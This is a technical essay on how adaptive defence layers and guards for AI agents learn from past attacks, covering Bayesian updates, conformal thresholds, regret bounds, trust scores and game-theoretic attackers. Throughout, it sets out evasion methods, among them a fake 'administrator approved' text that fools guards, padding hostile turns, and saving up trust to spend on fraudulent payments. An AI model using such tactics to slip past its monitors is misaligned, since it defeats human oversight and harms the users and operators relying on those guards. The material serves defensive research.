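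The mixture's log loss stayed low throughout. An average of many bad curves can give better probabilities than any single curve in the model, and Bayes' rule favours such averages. So the log-loss bound can hold while the posterior favours curves that are poor for the task. A defence can therefore forecast flags well and still make poor decisions about what to block.

Their repair is to learn more slowly by raising each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Murphy's Bayesian forecaster did the same with a power of 0.35. In odds form,

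> posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^η

SafeBayes chooses the learning rate η by going through the data in order. At each point, it calculates the expected loss in predicting the next observation with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest total. Scoring single hypotheses removes the advantage of averaging over bad curves. In one example with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian method did not solve the problem.

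Grünwald and van Ommen showed the failure in simulations but did not prove it for this setting, and they say it needs further study on real data. At a rate of 0.4, the layer in the session example would need four flags in a row instead of two to pass 20%.

Slower learning would not help against the disguised attacker, because it shrinks every step by the same proportion and leaves the direction unchanged. The probability the layer assigns to the attacker being innocent would still approach 1, only later. Adding a hypothesis with a 12% flag rate would correct the direction, but the evidence would grow by only 0.04 nats per turn, so the odds would take about 85 turns to rise enough to trigger a block. A better detector would help more than any change to the update rule.

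### A Bayesian model of the attack itself

A defence can try to reconstruct the original input as well as detect whether an input is hostile. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe the attacker as a random process that turns an original input x into a corrupted input x′ with probability P(x′ | x, θ), where θ is the protected model's weights. They assume that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged, so an altered picture of a 7 is still a 7.

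Their defence uses a Bayesian neural network, which keeps several possible sets of weights drawn from a posterior. For each incoming input, it considers a sample of clean training examples and calculates how likely each one was to become this input under the assumed attack. It then averages the predictions for those examples, giving more influence to the likelier originals. The offline variant counts every set of weights equally. The online variant updates on the corrupted input by giving each set a share proportional to

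> Σᵢ P(x′ | xᵢ, θ)

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. Sets of weights that explain the input better therefore count for more. No weights change, but the shares also don't carry over to the next input in the published formula, so the defence doesn't accumulate experience of an attacker.

Arce and colleagues tested the framework on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on three numerical datasets covering wine quality, building energy use and California house prices. The table shows results on MNIST for a 50-step attack that uses the model's gradients to find damaging changes to an image. Two of the defences change how the model is trained.

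| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Log loss, clean | Log loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Standard training on attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Training on a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Offline variant | 87% | 77% | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| Online variant | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The online variant was the most accurate under this attack, but only by a small margin over the offline variant, which was slightly ahead under another attack. Updating improved the probabilities much more clearly than accuracy, cutting log loss by more than half, but the probabilities were still poor. A forecaster who gave every digit a probability of 10% would have a log loss of 2.30, and the online variant's was higher than that even on clean images. An operator couldn't safely compare its probabilities with a blocking threshold.

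The online variant was also slow, taking about 2.5 seconds per MNIST image instead of 1.6 milliseconds. On the numerical data, though, it took only about five times as long as the undefended model. Arce and colleagues recommend the training-based defences when speed matters or inputs are large.

Applying this method to a language model would require a probability for every way an attacker might turn one request into another. Nobody has these probabilities, and Arce and colleagues acknowledge that there is no usable formula for them even for many attacks on images. If the real attacker behaves differently from the assumed one, the calculation is misspecified. Their tests included attacks that were not used in training, which is encouraging, but they did not test language models.

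### Why calibrated error rates fail against an opponent

An operator can try to avoid modelling the attacker by using conformal calibration, the method ConformalGuard uses to limit false positives. For an agent that proposes up to H actions in an episode, the operator sets the threshold so that the guard misses at most a fraction δ/H of a set of known violations. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that the probability of an unsafe episode is then at most δ.

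The proof's only assumption about violations is that those in the calibration set and those that occur in use are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. A new violation is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores, so its chance of scoring below all n calibration examples is at most 1/(n + 1). Adding the miss probabilities over H actions gives δ.

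Meeting this guarantee can require collecting a lot of data or blocking a lot of actions. To keep unsafe episodes below 5% over ten actions, the miss rate per action must be at most 0.5%, which takes at least 199 known violations. With fewer, only a threshold that blocks everything meets the target. Ray tested 23 guards on short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them violations, and used about half of the violations for calibration. With a target miss rate of 5% for a single action, every guard had to block everything, as expected from the formula with so few examples. With a 10% target, a guard based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

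Blocking an action can also lead the agent to try another, which may be worse, so measurements made without a guard may not predict what happens with one. Ray reran an agent on 389 tasks with and without each of two guards. The stricter guard prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. For the more lenient guard, the figures were 29 and 22.

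The larger problem is an opponent who chooses the inputs. Ray considers an attacker who can change what the guard sees, for example by adding a limited amount of text to a tool's output, without changing the harmful action itself. The violations in use then no longer resemble the unattacked ones in the calibration set. If such changes can raise the miss rate per action by at most η̄, the new limit on unsafe episodes is

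> δ + H · η̄

or 100% if that is smaller. In an experiment with 11 guards, Ray added a single prepared text of 16 tokens that claimed an administrator had approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight guards, while the results for the other three were inconclusive. With ten actions per episode, even a rise of 20 points would push the formula above 100%, which leaves no guarantee at all.

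Ray's repair subtracts η̄ from the permitted miss rate before choosing the threshold. This works only if η̄ is smaller than δ/H, or 0.5 percentage points in the ten-action example, and the stricter threshold will usually block more legitimate actions. The operator must also prove an upper limit on η̄ for every change the attacker could make. Testing attacks can't establish that limit, because a stronger, untested attack may exist.

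## What can still be guaranteed when the attacker changes?

Regret is the layer's total loss minus the loss that the best fixed choice, picked in hindsight, would have had on the same sequence of events. Some methods keep regret small on every possible sequence. Unlike Ray's guarantee, these regret bounds need no proven limit on how much an attacker can raise the guard's miss rate.

Suppose an operator must choose one of eight filters for each of 10,000 requests. A missed attack has a loss of 1, a false block 0.25, and a correct decision 0. This keeps the four-to-one loss ratio from the session example.

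### Choosing among filters without a model of the attacker

An obvious rule is to use whichever filter has the lowest total loss so far. This works well if each filter's performance is steady, but *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that it can fail badly with only two choices. One has losses of 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second request onwards, the rule always picks the choice that loses 1. Over 10,000 requests the rule loses nearly 10,000, while either choice alone loses about 5,000.

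Hedge is a method that avoids this by making the choice partly random. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits it to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. Every filter starts with the same weight, and after each request the layer calculates

> new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The layer rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and uses each filter with a probability equal to its weight. The learning rate η controls how much a single loss affects the weights.

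Bayes' rule is a special case of Hedge. Suppose the layer weighs forecasters instead of filters, with log loss and a learning rate of 1. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the update multiplies its weight by e^(ln p), which equals p, the likelihood. The weights are therefore posterior probabilities. With any other learning rate η, the update multiplies the weight by p^η, as SafeBayes does.

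The proof of Hedge's guarantee uses an intermediate quantity, the mix loss, which is −1/η times the logarithm of the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). Over T requests, the total mix loss exceeds the loss of the best of K filters by at most (ln K)/η. The reason is the same one that limited the cost of a wrong prior to ln(1/prior). If losses lie between 0 and 1, the layer's expected loss also exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8 per request. Adding the two gives

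> expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

A high learning rate shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives

> expected regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2)

With eight filters and 10,000 requests, the learning rate should be about 0.04, and the expected regret is at most 102. That equals 102 extra missed attacks or 408 extra false blocks, and is about 1% of the largest possible loss. With 16 filters, the bound rises only to 118. De Rooij and colleagues note that this bound matches the known lower bound on worst-case regret, so no method can do much better on the hardest sequences.

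The limit holds even if the attacker sees the weights before choosing each request, as long as they can't predict the random draw. The limit is much larger than the 2.1 nats (ln 8) that a Bayesian mixture of eight forecasters can lose, because a layer that must pick one filter can't average a block with an approval the way the mixture averages forecasts.

An operator who doesn't know in advance how many requests will arrive can't calculate the best learning rate. De Rooij and colleagues' AdaHedge instead lowers the rate based on its results so far. But as with a Bayesian mixture, the guarantee is only relative to the best filter. If a new jailbreak gets past all eight filters, Hedge can have zero regret even though every attack succeeds.

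### When the layer sees only one result

Hedge needs to know how every filter would have done on each request. If the filters only label requests, the operator can run all eight in the background and score them once the true label arrives, using roughly eight times the compute. This doesn't work for defences that change what happens next, such as rewriting a web page or asking the user to confirm a payment, because nobody sees how the agent would have behaved under the defences that the layer didn't use.

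*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) adapts Hedge to this situation. Its algorithm, EXP3, divides each reward (here, 1 minus the loss) by the probability of the choice that produced it. If the layer uses a filter 5% of the time, a reward of 1 counts as 20. This makes up for the 95% of requests when the filter gets no credit, so the estimated rewards are correct on average.

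EXP3 also sends a fixed share of requests to filters picked uniformly at random. Like the randomness in Thompson sampling, this gives a good filter another chance after a bad start. In the example, the recommended share is about 3%, so each filter gets at least 0.4% of the requests. But the layer sometimes uses a filter despite good evidence that it is weak, possibly during a real attack.

The estimates are correct on average but can still be very noisy, because a reward from a rarely used filter can be multiplied by up to about 257. This raises the regret limit to 2.63 × √(TK ln K), or about 1,070 in the example instead of 102. Auer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make worst-case regret grow more slowly than √(KT), so most of this gap comes from the missing information.

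Both guarantees depend on random choice. RiskGate chooses its thresholds deterministically, so there is always some sequence on which the threshold it picks fails every time and the others succeed.

### Why a confident layer reacts slowly

The guarantees for Hedge and EXP3 are relative to one filter used for all 10,000 requests. This is a weak standard if attackers change their methods halfway through.

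Suppose that filter A has an average loss of 0.1 over the first 5,000 requests and filter B has 0.2. Then a new jailbreak raises A's average loss to 0.4, while B's stays at 0.2. A's total loss is 500 lower than B's at that point, and the gap shrinks by only 0.2 per request. Hedge will therefore take another 2,500 requests to give B as much weight as A, whatever the learning rate. Over those requests, it loses about 500 more than an operator who switched to B immediately.

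This delay is far too long, but it doesn't violate the regret bound, which compares the layer with the best fixed filter in hindsight. That filter is A until 7,500 requests have passed, when both filters have a total loss of 1,500.

Koolen and de Rooij explain in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) why ordinary Bayesian updating has the same weakness. A Bayesian mixture assumes that one forecaster is best throughout, so its posterior quickly concentrates on the one with the best record, and no step moves probability back to the others. The session example had this problem too, since the layer needed nine flags to block after 20 clean turns.

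### Keeping some weight in reserve

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a simple remedy known as fixed share. After the usual update, every filter gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the layer divides the total equally among all K filters:

> next weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K

No filter's weight can then fall below α/K, so a filter that has done badly for months can regain weight quickly. With α = 0 this is ordinary Hedge, and with α = 1 the weights are always equal and the layer learns nothing. The 1% chance of a hijack in the session example did the same thing in one direction, moving a little probability from "benign" to "hostile" before every turn.

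The guarantee now compares the layer with the best way of splitting the sequence into m stretches and using the best filter in each. For log loss, Koolen and de Rooij give the limit

> extra loss ≤ m ln K + (m − 1) ln(1/α) + (T − m) ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term is the loss from finding the right filter in each stretch, the second is the loss from each switch, and the third is a small loss for every request without a switch. With eight filters, 10,000 requests and one switch, the best α is about 0.01%, and the limit is 14.4 nats.

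Replacing ln K in the Hedge bound with this quantity gives a limit of 268 on the extra loss from block-or-allow decisions, compared with an operator who switched from A to B at exactly the right moment. With the matching learning rate, B would catch up with A after at most about 530 requests instead of 2,500.

The operator has to choose α without knowing how often attackers will change their methods. In the example, an α of 1% is 100 times too high. The third term alone then adds about 100 nats, and the limit on regret rises from 268 to 739. Setting α too low does little harm if the attacker switches only once, but each further switch then adds a lot to the limit.

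Attackers also return to old methods. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) handles this by moving the reserved weight towards the weights the layer held in the past, instead of dividing it equally. A filter that was once the best then regains weight faster than one that never was. This could matter for a large policy memory. If only five of 1,000 rules are ever the best choice, finding the right one again adds about 1.6 nats to the bound instead of 6.9. However, the layer has to store information about its past weights, and the bound's term for the timing of each switch roughly doubles.

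### Detecting the change, or forgetting the past

Fixed share prepares for a change without trying to work out whether one has happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate the probability of every possible time since the last change, which they call the run length. After each observation, either the run gets one step longer or a change resets it to zero:

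> P(run = r + 1) ∝ P(run = r) · P(observation | run = r) · (1 − h)
>
> P(run = 0) ∝ Σᵣ P(run = r) · P(observation | run = r) · h

The hazard rate h is the assumed probability of a change at each step. Each run length has its own forecast, based only on the data since that run began.

Suppose a filter has stopped 98 of 100 attacks and then misses three in a row. The layer starts each run with a Beta distribution with a = b = 1, and h is 1 in 1,000. To keep the arithmetic short, this example considers only two explanations, that nothing has changed or that everything changed just before the first miss. The probability of a change is 2% after one miss, 23% after two and 82% after three. Averaged over the two explanations, the layer's estimate of the share of attacks the filter will stop is then about 33%. A single Beta score that counts all 103 results equally would still be 94%.

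The speed depends on h. If h were 1 in 100, two misses would raise the probability of a change to 75%. But a filter that reliably stops 98% of attacks will miss two in a row by chance about four times in 10,000 attacks, and each time the layer would largely discard a good record. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that researchers judge all such detectors by their false-alarm rate and their delay before detection.

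The exact method's memory use also grows over time, because it has to store a probability for every run length up to the present, as *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) points out. A more serious problem for a defence is that the method assumes the data within each run are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An attacker who changes methods gradually violates this assumption and leaves no clear changepoint for the layer to detect.

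Forgetting is simpler and needs no date. Nipu and colleagues' trust scores and RiskGate's rewards already use it. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, A's lead over B in the earlier example never grows much beyond 10, compared with 500 without forgetting. When the new jailbreak arrives, B catches up after about 40 requests.

In return, the layer's estimates stay imprecise however long a filter has been in use. With that factor, the estimated error rate of a filter that is wrong 10% of the time has a typical random error of about 2 percentage points, so the layer can't reliably distinguish it from a filter that is wrong 12% of the time. The layer also forgets rare attacks. After 1,000 further requests, the evidence from a successful attack has less than one ten-thousandth of its original weight, so an attacker can wait for it to fade.

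### Steering a threshold towards a target

Ray's conformal threshold was valid only if violations in use resembled those in the calibration set. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption by correcting the threshold after each result. In a guard, the setting they adjust would be the miss rate used to pick a threshold from past scores. After each violation with a known label, the layer calculates

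> new setting = old setting + step × (target − error)

where the error is 1 if the guard missed the violation and 0 if it caught it. A miss makes the guard stricter and a catch makes it slightly more lenient. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, 19 catches cancel one miss.

This simple rule has a guarantee that holds on every sequence. A setting below 0 makes the guard block everything, so it can't miss, and the setting rises again. A setting above 1 makes it allow everything, so every violation is a miss, and the setting falls. The setting therefore always stays close to the range from 0 to 1, and its total movement is the step multiplied by the gap between the expected and actual number of misses. That gap can't grow without limit. For a starting setting a₁ and T violations,

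> |average error − target| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + step) / (T × step)

With a starting value of 5%, the average miss rate over 10,000 violations is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target. After 1,000 violations the margin is 19 points, which is almost useless for a 5% target. A larger step narrows the margin but makes the threshold swing more widely.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, using ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. A version with a fixed setting failed badly on the stock of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed near 90%. Basing each correction on a weighted average of past errors, with a forgetting factor of 0.95, gave almost identical results, though the setting moved more smoothly.

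Markets don't respond to one forecaster's threshold as an attacker would, but the guarantee holds in both cases, provided the labels are correct. If the judge overlooks half of the guard's misses, the recorded miss rate can settle at 5% while the true rate is about 9.5%.

### A correct average can hide the worst errors

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only how many errors occur. Suppose that of 10,000 violations, 500 are fraudulent payments costing $10,000 each and the rest are minor breaches costing $10 each. The guard misses 5% of them. If the misses are spread evenly, 25 large payments get through and the total cost is about $255,000. If all 500 misses are large payments, the cost is $5 million at the same average error rate.

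An attacker has a strong incentive to aim for the second outcome, which the guarantee allows. The guarantee would hold even for a guard that ignored its input and approved one violation in 20 at random.

The operator can keep a separate setting for large payments, much as *Beyond Aggregate Risk* used a separate threshold for each role. But this leaves only 500 relevant violations, and with a step of 0.005 the margin grows to 38 percentage points. A step of 0.05 narrows the margin to 4 points but makes the threshold swing sharply. One miss would move the setting from 5% to 0.25%, and the guard would probably block many legitimate payments until the setting recovered.

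Hedge can take costs into account directly, because its losses don't have to be counts of errors, but the losses must be scaled so that the largest possible one equals 1. If the largest loss is a $10,000 payment, a regret limit of 102 means $1.02 million.

### The attacks another defence would have met

A deeper limitation of all the regret bounds so far is that they compare the layer with a fixed filter facing the same sequence of attacks, even though an adaptive attacker would have responded differently to that filter.

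Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, put this into a definition. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss on request t when the layer has used filters x₁ to xₜ. The loss can depend on every earlier choice because the attacker may have reacted to it. Then

> ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)
>
> policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

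Ordinary regret compares the layer's total loss with what it would have lost by using filter y on the same requests, even though the attacker chose those requests in reaction to the filters the layer actually used. As Arora and colleagues point out, this could never happen. Policy regret uses the total loss the layer would have had if it had used y from the start and the attacker had reacted to that. If the layer chooses at random, both kinds of regret use expected losses.

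Ordinary regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose one of the eight filters has a flaw that lets an attacker steal an administrator's password, unnoticed, on the first request. With the password, the attacker succeeds on every later request, whichever filter is in use. A layer that starts with equal weights picks the flawed filter first with probability 1/8. If it does, all eight filters fail on the remaining 9,999 requests, so the layer's ordinary regret is zero. But using any other filter from the start would have lost nothing, so the layer's expected policy regret is about 1,250.

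Arora and colleagues use a trap of this kind to prove that, if the attacker's memory is unrestricted, no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of requests. Every learner has some filter it might choose first, and there may be an attacker for whom that choice triggers the trap. Seeing the results of all eight filters wouldn't help, because the damage depends on the first choice, which the learner makes before it sees any results.

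A learner can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking attacks that defeat every filter equally. Such a learner, they write, is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. That seems too strong for a real defence layer, since much of its traffic comes from legitimate users and from attackers who replay fixed lists of prompts. A different filter would have received much the same inputs from them.

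Guarantees become possible again if the attacker's memory is bounded, meaning that each loss depends only on the current choice and the previous m. Arora and colleagues then have the layer keep the same filter for a batch of requests and give the learning algorithm only the average loss of the batch. Only the first m requests in each batch still reflect earlier filters. After that, the attacker is responding to the current filter alone, and the layer sees what using it continuously would be like. Applied to EXP3, with batches of the right length, this gives

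> policy regret ≤ (m + 1) · (7K ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + smaller terms

The limit grows more slowly than T, so the regret per request approaches zero, but slowly. With eight filters and an attacker who remembers only the previous choice, the main term is about 4,500 for 10,000 requests, or 45% of the largest possible loss. For a million requests, with batches of about 20, it is about 98,000, or 10%. If the attacker remembers ten previous choices, it rises to more than 50%. Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better algorithm could lower these limits.

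Whether an attacker's memory is bounded depends partly on the operator. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, attackers kept their history for at most 15 rounds before restarting. Outside the experiments, no such reset prevents an attacker from reusing a stolen password or a published jailbreak. Arora and colleagues compare their bounded-memory assumption to earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that a learner can eventually succeed in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. An operator who can quickly cancel passwords and reverse payments brings the system closer to that condition, because past mistakes then stop affecting later requests.

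## How can an attacker profit from knowing the update rule?

Hedge's regret bound holds even if the attacker knows the update rule, but it doesn't measure how much the attacker gains from knowing it. A learning-aware attacker can predict how the layer will respond to each move and plan several moves ahead. Trust scores are the simplest to exploit, because an attacker can behave well until its score is high and then attack.

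### Saving up trust and spending it

Suppose an operator gives an agent extra permissions whenever its Beta score, starting from a = b = 1, is above 0.98. After 49 clean operations the score is 50/51, or 0.9804, and the agent gets the permissions. If it continues to 1,000 clean operations, it can then commit 19 violations and still score 1,001/1,021, which is also 0.9804. In the long run, every 49 clean operations allow one more violation. This ratio favours the attacker if the clean operations are balance enquiries and the violations are fraudulent payments.

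A forgetting factor prevents the burst of 19 violations by limiting how much trust the attacker can build up. With Nipu and colleagues' update rule, a failure weight of 1 and a forgetting factor of 0.95, the value of a levels off at 20. One violation by a long-trusted agent then lowers its score to 19/20, or 0.95, and the agent loses its permissions. But the violation's weight also decays, and 18 clean operations bring the score back above 0.98. Traces of earlier violations make the wait slightly longer in later cycles, but the attacker can still commit about one violation in every 25 operations, twice the long-run rate under plain counting.

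These figures depend on Nipu and colleagues' rule shrinking the starting values along with everything else. If a designer kept a = b = 1 permanently and applied forgetting only to later evidence, the score could never exceed 21/22, or 0.955, and no agent would qualify.

Weighting failures more heavily gives limited protection. Under plain counting, a weight of 10 cuts the allowed violations from 19 to one, but an attacker with 10,000 clean operations is again allowed 20. With forgetting, the same weight raises the wait after a first violation from 18 clean operations to 63. The wait grows slowly with the weight because the evidence shrinks by 5% at every step, whatever its initial size.

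A permanent limit on high-stakes actions instead reduces how much an attacker can gain from being trusted. If a person must approve every payment above $1,000, whatever the agent's score, 19 fraudulent payments can't bring in more than $19,000. The operator can also withdraw a permission after one serious violation until a person restores it, so an attacker can commit only one violation after 1,000 clean operations. But honest agents always need approval for large payments, and they can lose a permission because of one mistaken verdict by the judge. An attacker who can easily open a new account can also start again.

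In SAFEFLOW, Li and colleagues make it harder for an agent to build a reputation through operations on less sensitive data. They weight an operation on data at trust level L by c · e^(−kL), where c and k are positive constants. With k = 1, an operation on data three levels less sensitive counts a twentieth as much. But one violation in the last 100 operations need not rule out promotion, so an agent could qualify to regain a level immediately after losing it.

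Padding also works within a single session. In the session example, each unflagged turn lowers the layer's probability of hostility. An attacker who makes only one turn in four hostile has an overall flag rate of about 19%, below the 26% above which the odds of hostility grow, so that probability tends to fall as the attack continues. The operator can add a hypothesis for padded attacks with a 19% flag rate, but with a prior of 1%, the layer would take about 27 turns on average to reach the blocking threshold, and about seven of them would be hostile.

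### When the defender has to move first

Game theorists study this kind of planning with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to how often it will protect each target, and the attacker then chooses one to attack. The attacker knows the probabilities but can't predict where the guard will be on a given day. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) reports that the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police use algorithms based on such games.

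*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. One guard can protect target A or target B, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from B and nothing from a failed attack. The defender's best plan is to protect A 75% of the time and B 25%, which gives the attacker an expected gain of 0.75 from either target. By convention, the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour, because the defender could make A the better target by protecting it slightly less. So the attacker chooses A, and the defender's expected loss is 0.25.

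To find this plan, the defender must know that A is worth three times as much as B to the attacker. A defender who doesn't know this can try different plans and watch how attackers respond. Balcan and colleagues study the case where each round brings an attacker from a known list of types, in an order that an opponent chose beforehand. They divide the possible plans into regions within which no type changes its target. The best plan lies at a corner of a region or arbitrarily close to one, so the defender can choose among a finite set of plans, much as Hedge chooses among filters.

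Balcan and colleagues' regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, if the defender learns each attacker's type, and with T^(2/3) if it sees only which target was attacked. Like policy regret, their measure accounts for how each attacker would have responded to the best fixed plan. But they prove that regret can grow in proportion to T if attackers can have any preferences.

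These bounds also assume that every attacker takes the best target available in the current round. An attacker who expects to return may gain more by choosing a different target.

### Pretending to want something else

In the two-target game, suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and protects each half the time.

| Attacker's behaviour | Protection of A and B | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
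|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 75% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Acts as if A were worth 1 | 50% and 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker then attacks A and gains twice as much as before. The defender can't detect the lie, because an attacker who really valued both targets equally might also choose A.

Gan and colleagues prove that in security games it is always optimal for the attacker to lead the defender to its own maximin plan, the one that limits the worst possible loss. The defender could have computed that plan from its own losses without observing anyone, so it gains nothing by learning. The result excludes both sides' losses while the defender is learning and assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) considers defenders who learn from the attacker's payoffs as well as its choices, and treats the attacker's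 choice of lie as an optimisation problem.

The defender can make lying unprofitable by sometimes using a plan that doesn't look best. In the example, it could protect B 49% of the time instead of 50% whenever it learns that the targets are equally attractive. An attacker who really valued them equally would then choose B. The impostor must do the same to keep up the pretence, and gains only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would gain by behaving honestly.

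Gan and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that chooses, in advance, a plan for each attacker type the defender might learn about. The plans give no type a reason to lie, and they maximise the share of the payoff from truthful attackers that the defender keeps in the worst case. The algorithm runs efficiently but needs a finite list of attacker types. For longer or unknown lists, they suggest making the outcome of ties partly random, which makes lying riskier without reducing an honest attacker's payoff.

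They tested both remedies in randomly generated games. When all the types were random, ignoring manipulation reduced the defender's payoff very little. When they added one type that wanted exactly what hurt the defender most, the other types could gain by imitating it. The naive defender then did much worse, while the best policy sometimes recovered almost all of the loss. Such an attacker is easy to imagine in security, so the second test is probably more relevant.

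*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, in which a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher's preferences change with market prices. A poacher of type A can imitate type B, which reduces the ranger's average payoff to 0. The ranger can prevent this by shifting the patrols against type B very slightly, so that type B attacks the second area instead of the first. This lowers the ranger's payoff by 0.005 when the poacher really is type B, but type A would now be worse off imitating type B, so the ranger's average payoff rises to 0.2475.

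Finding the best remedy is harder outside security games. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that in general Stackelberg games with many types, even a reasonably good approximation is computationally intractable, although the problem is manageable for a small, fixed number of types. The defender can do better still by choosing its response to each type at random from a set of plans. If it also requires that no type gain by lying, it can find the best such policy efficiently.

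### Exploiting a learner's long memory

The attacker can also take the leader's role and exploit a layer that adapts to past attacks. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what such an attacker can gain with the Stackelberg value. Here, that value is the most the attacker could gain per round by committing to one fixed mixture of attacks while the layer responds as well as possible.

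A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for Hedge and EXP3. Both are also mean-based, which means they nearly always use the choice with the best total so far once its lead is large. Deng and colleagues show that in some games an attacker can get more than the Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner.

Their proof uses a small game. In the version below, the learner chooses among three filters and the optimiser chooses between two attack methods. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff and then the layer's, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

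| | Filter L | Filter M | Filter R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Method 2 | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed mixture earns the attacker more than 0. The attacker gains from method 2 only against filter R, and if the attacker uses it more than half the time, M becomes the layer's best response.

The attacker can do much better by using method 1 for the first 5,000 rounds and method 2 for the next 5,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that the layer always uses the filter with the highest total. In the first half it uses L and the attacker gains nothing directly, but by the end L has a total of 500, R has 0 and M has −5,000. After the switch, L loses 1 per round and falls behind R after 500 rounds. M, the only filter that would stop method 2, now gains 1 per round but needs the whole second half to make up its losses. The layer therefore uses R for about 4,500 rounds,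 each worth 2 to the attacker. This gives the attacker about 9,000 in total, or 0.9 per round instead of 0.

The layer's regret is zero. Its total payoff is 0, and so is that of using M or R throughout. The mistake shows up only in swap regret, which looks separately at the rounds on which the layer used each filter:

> swap regret = Σ over filters f of (best total any one filter would have had on the rounds when the layer used f − the layer's total on those rounds)

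In the 4,500 rounds where the learner used R, it would have gained 4,500 more by using M. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so it would not keep using R under these conditions.

Deng and colleagues prove that no attacker can do better than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. Each filter the learner uses must be close to the best response to the attacker's average behaviour on the rounds when that filter is in use. Each group of rounds therefore resembles an ordinary Stackelberg game, in which the attacker can't get more than the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) explains that the attacker's best long-run plan is to use its Stackelberg strategy every round.

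This protection is available in practice, because Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if the learner has only two choices or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Otherwise, the learner needs low swap regret, because *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that an attacker can gain a lasting advantage in some game against any learner without it.

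A forgetting factor of 0.99 would also have helped in this game. M's bad record would have faded, and the attacker's profitable run would have lasted about 60 rounds instead of 4,500. But forgetting does not provide the same general guarantee.

Like an ordinary regret guarantee, this guarantee is of little use if all the filters are poor, because the Stackelberg value is then high. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also warns that the attacker's advantage over the Stackelberg value can take a very long time to disappear.

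### How far the game results apply to AI guards

None of these game-theoretic works tests an AI guard, so applying their results to one is an inference. The games have a fixed list of moves with known payoffs, while a real attacker can invent a new kind of prompt. The learner in Deng and colleagues' game also sees its true payoffs, while a guard depends on a fallible judge. SED has no proven regret bound of either kind.

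The mathematical guarantees also weaken in situations that resemble real deployments. A guard usually doesn't know whether a user is legitimate or an attacker, so it is playing a Bayesian game. An agent's session has many linked steps, which makes it an extensive-form game. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that no-swap-regret is not enough to prevent manipulation in either kind of game.

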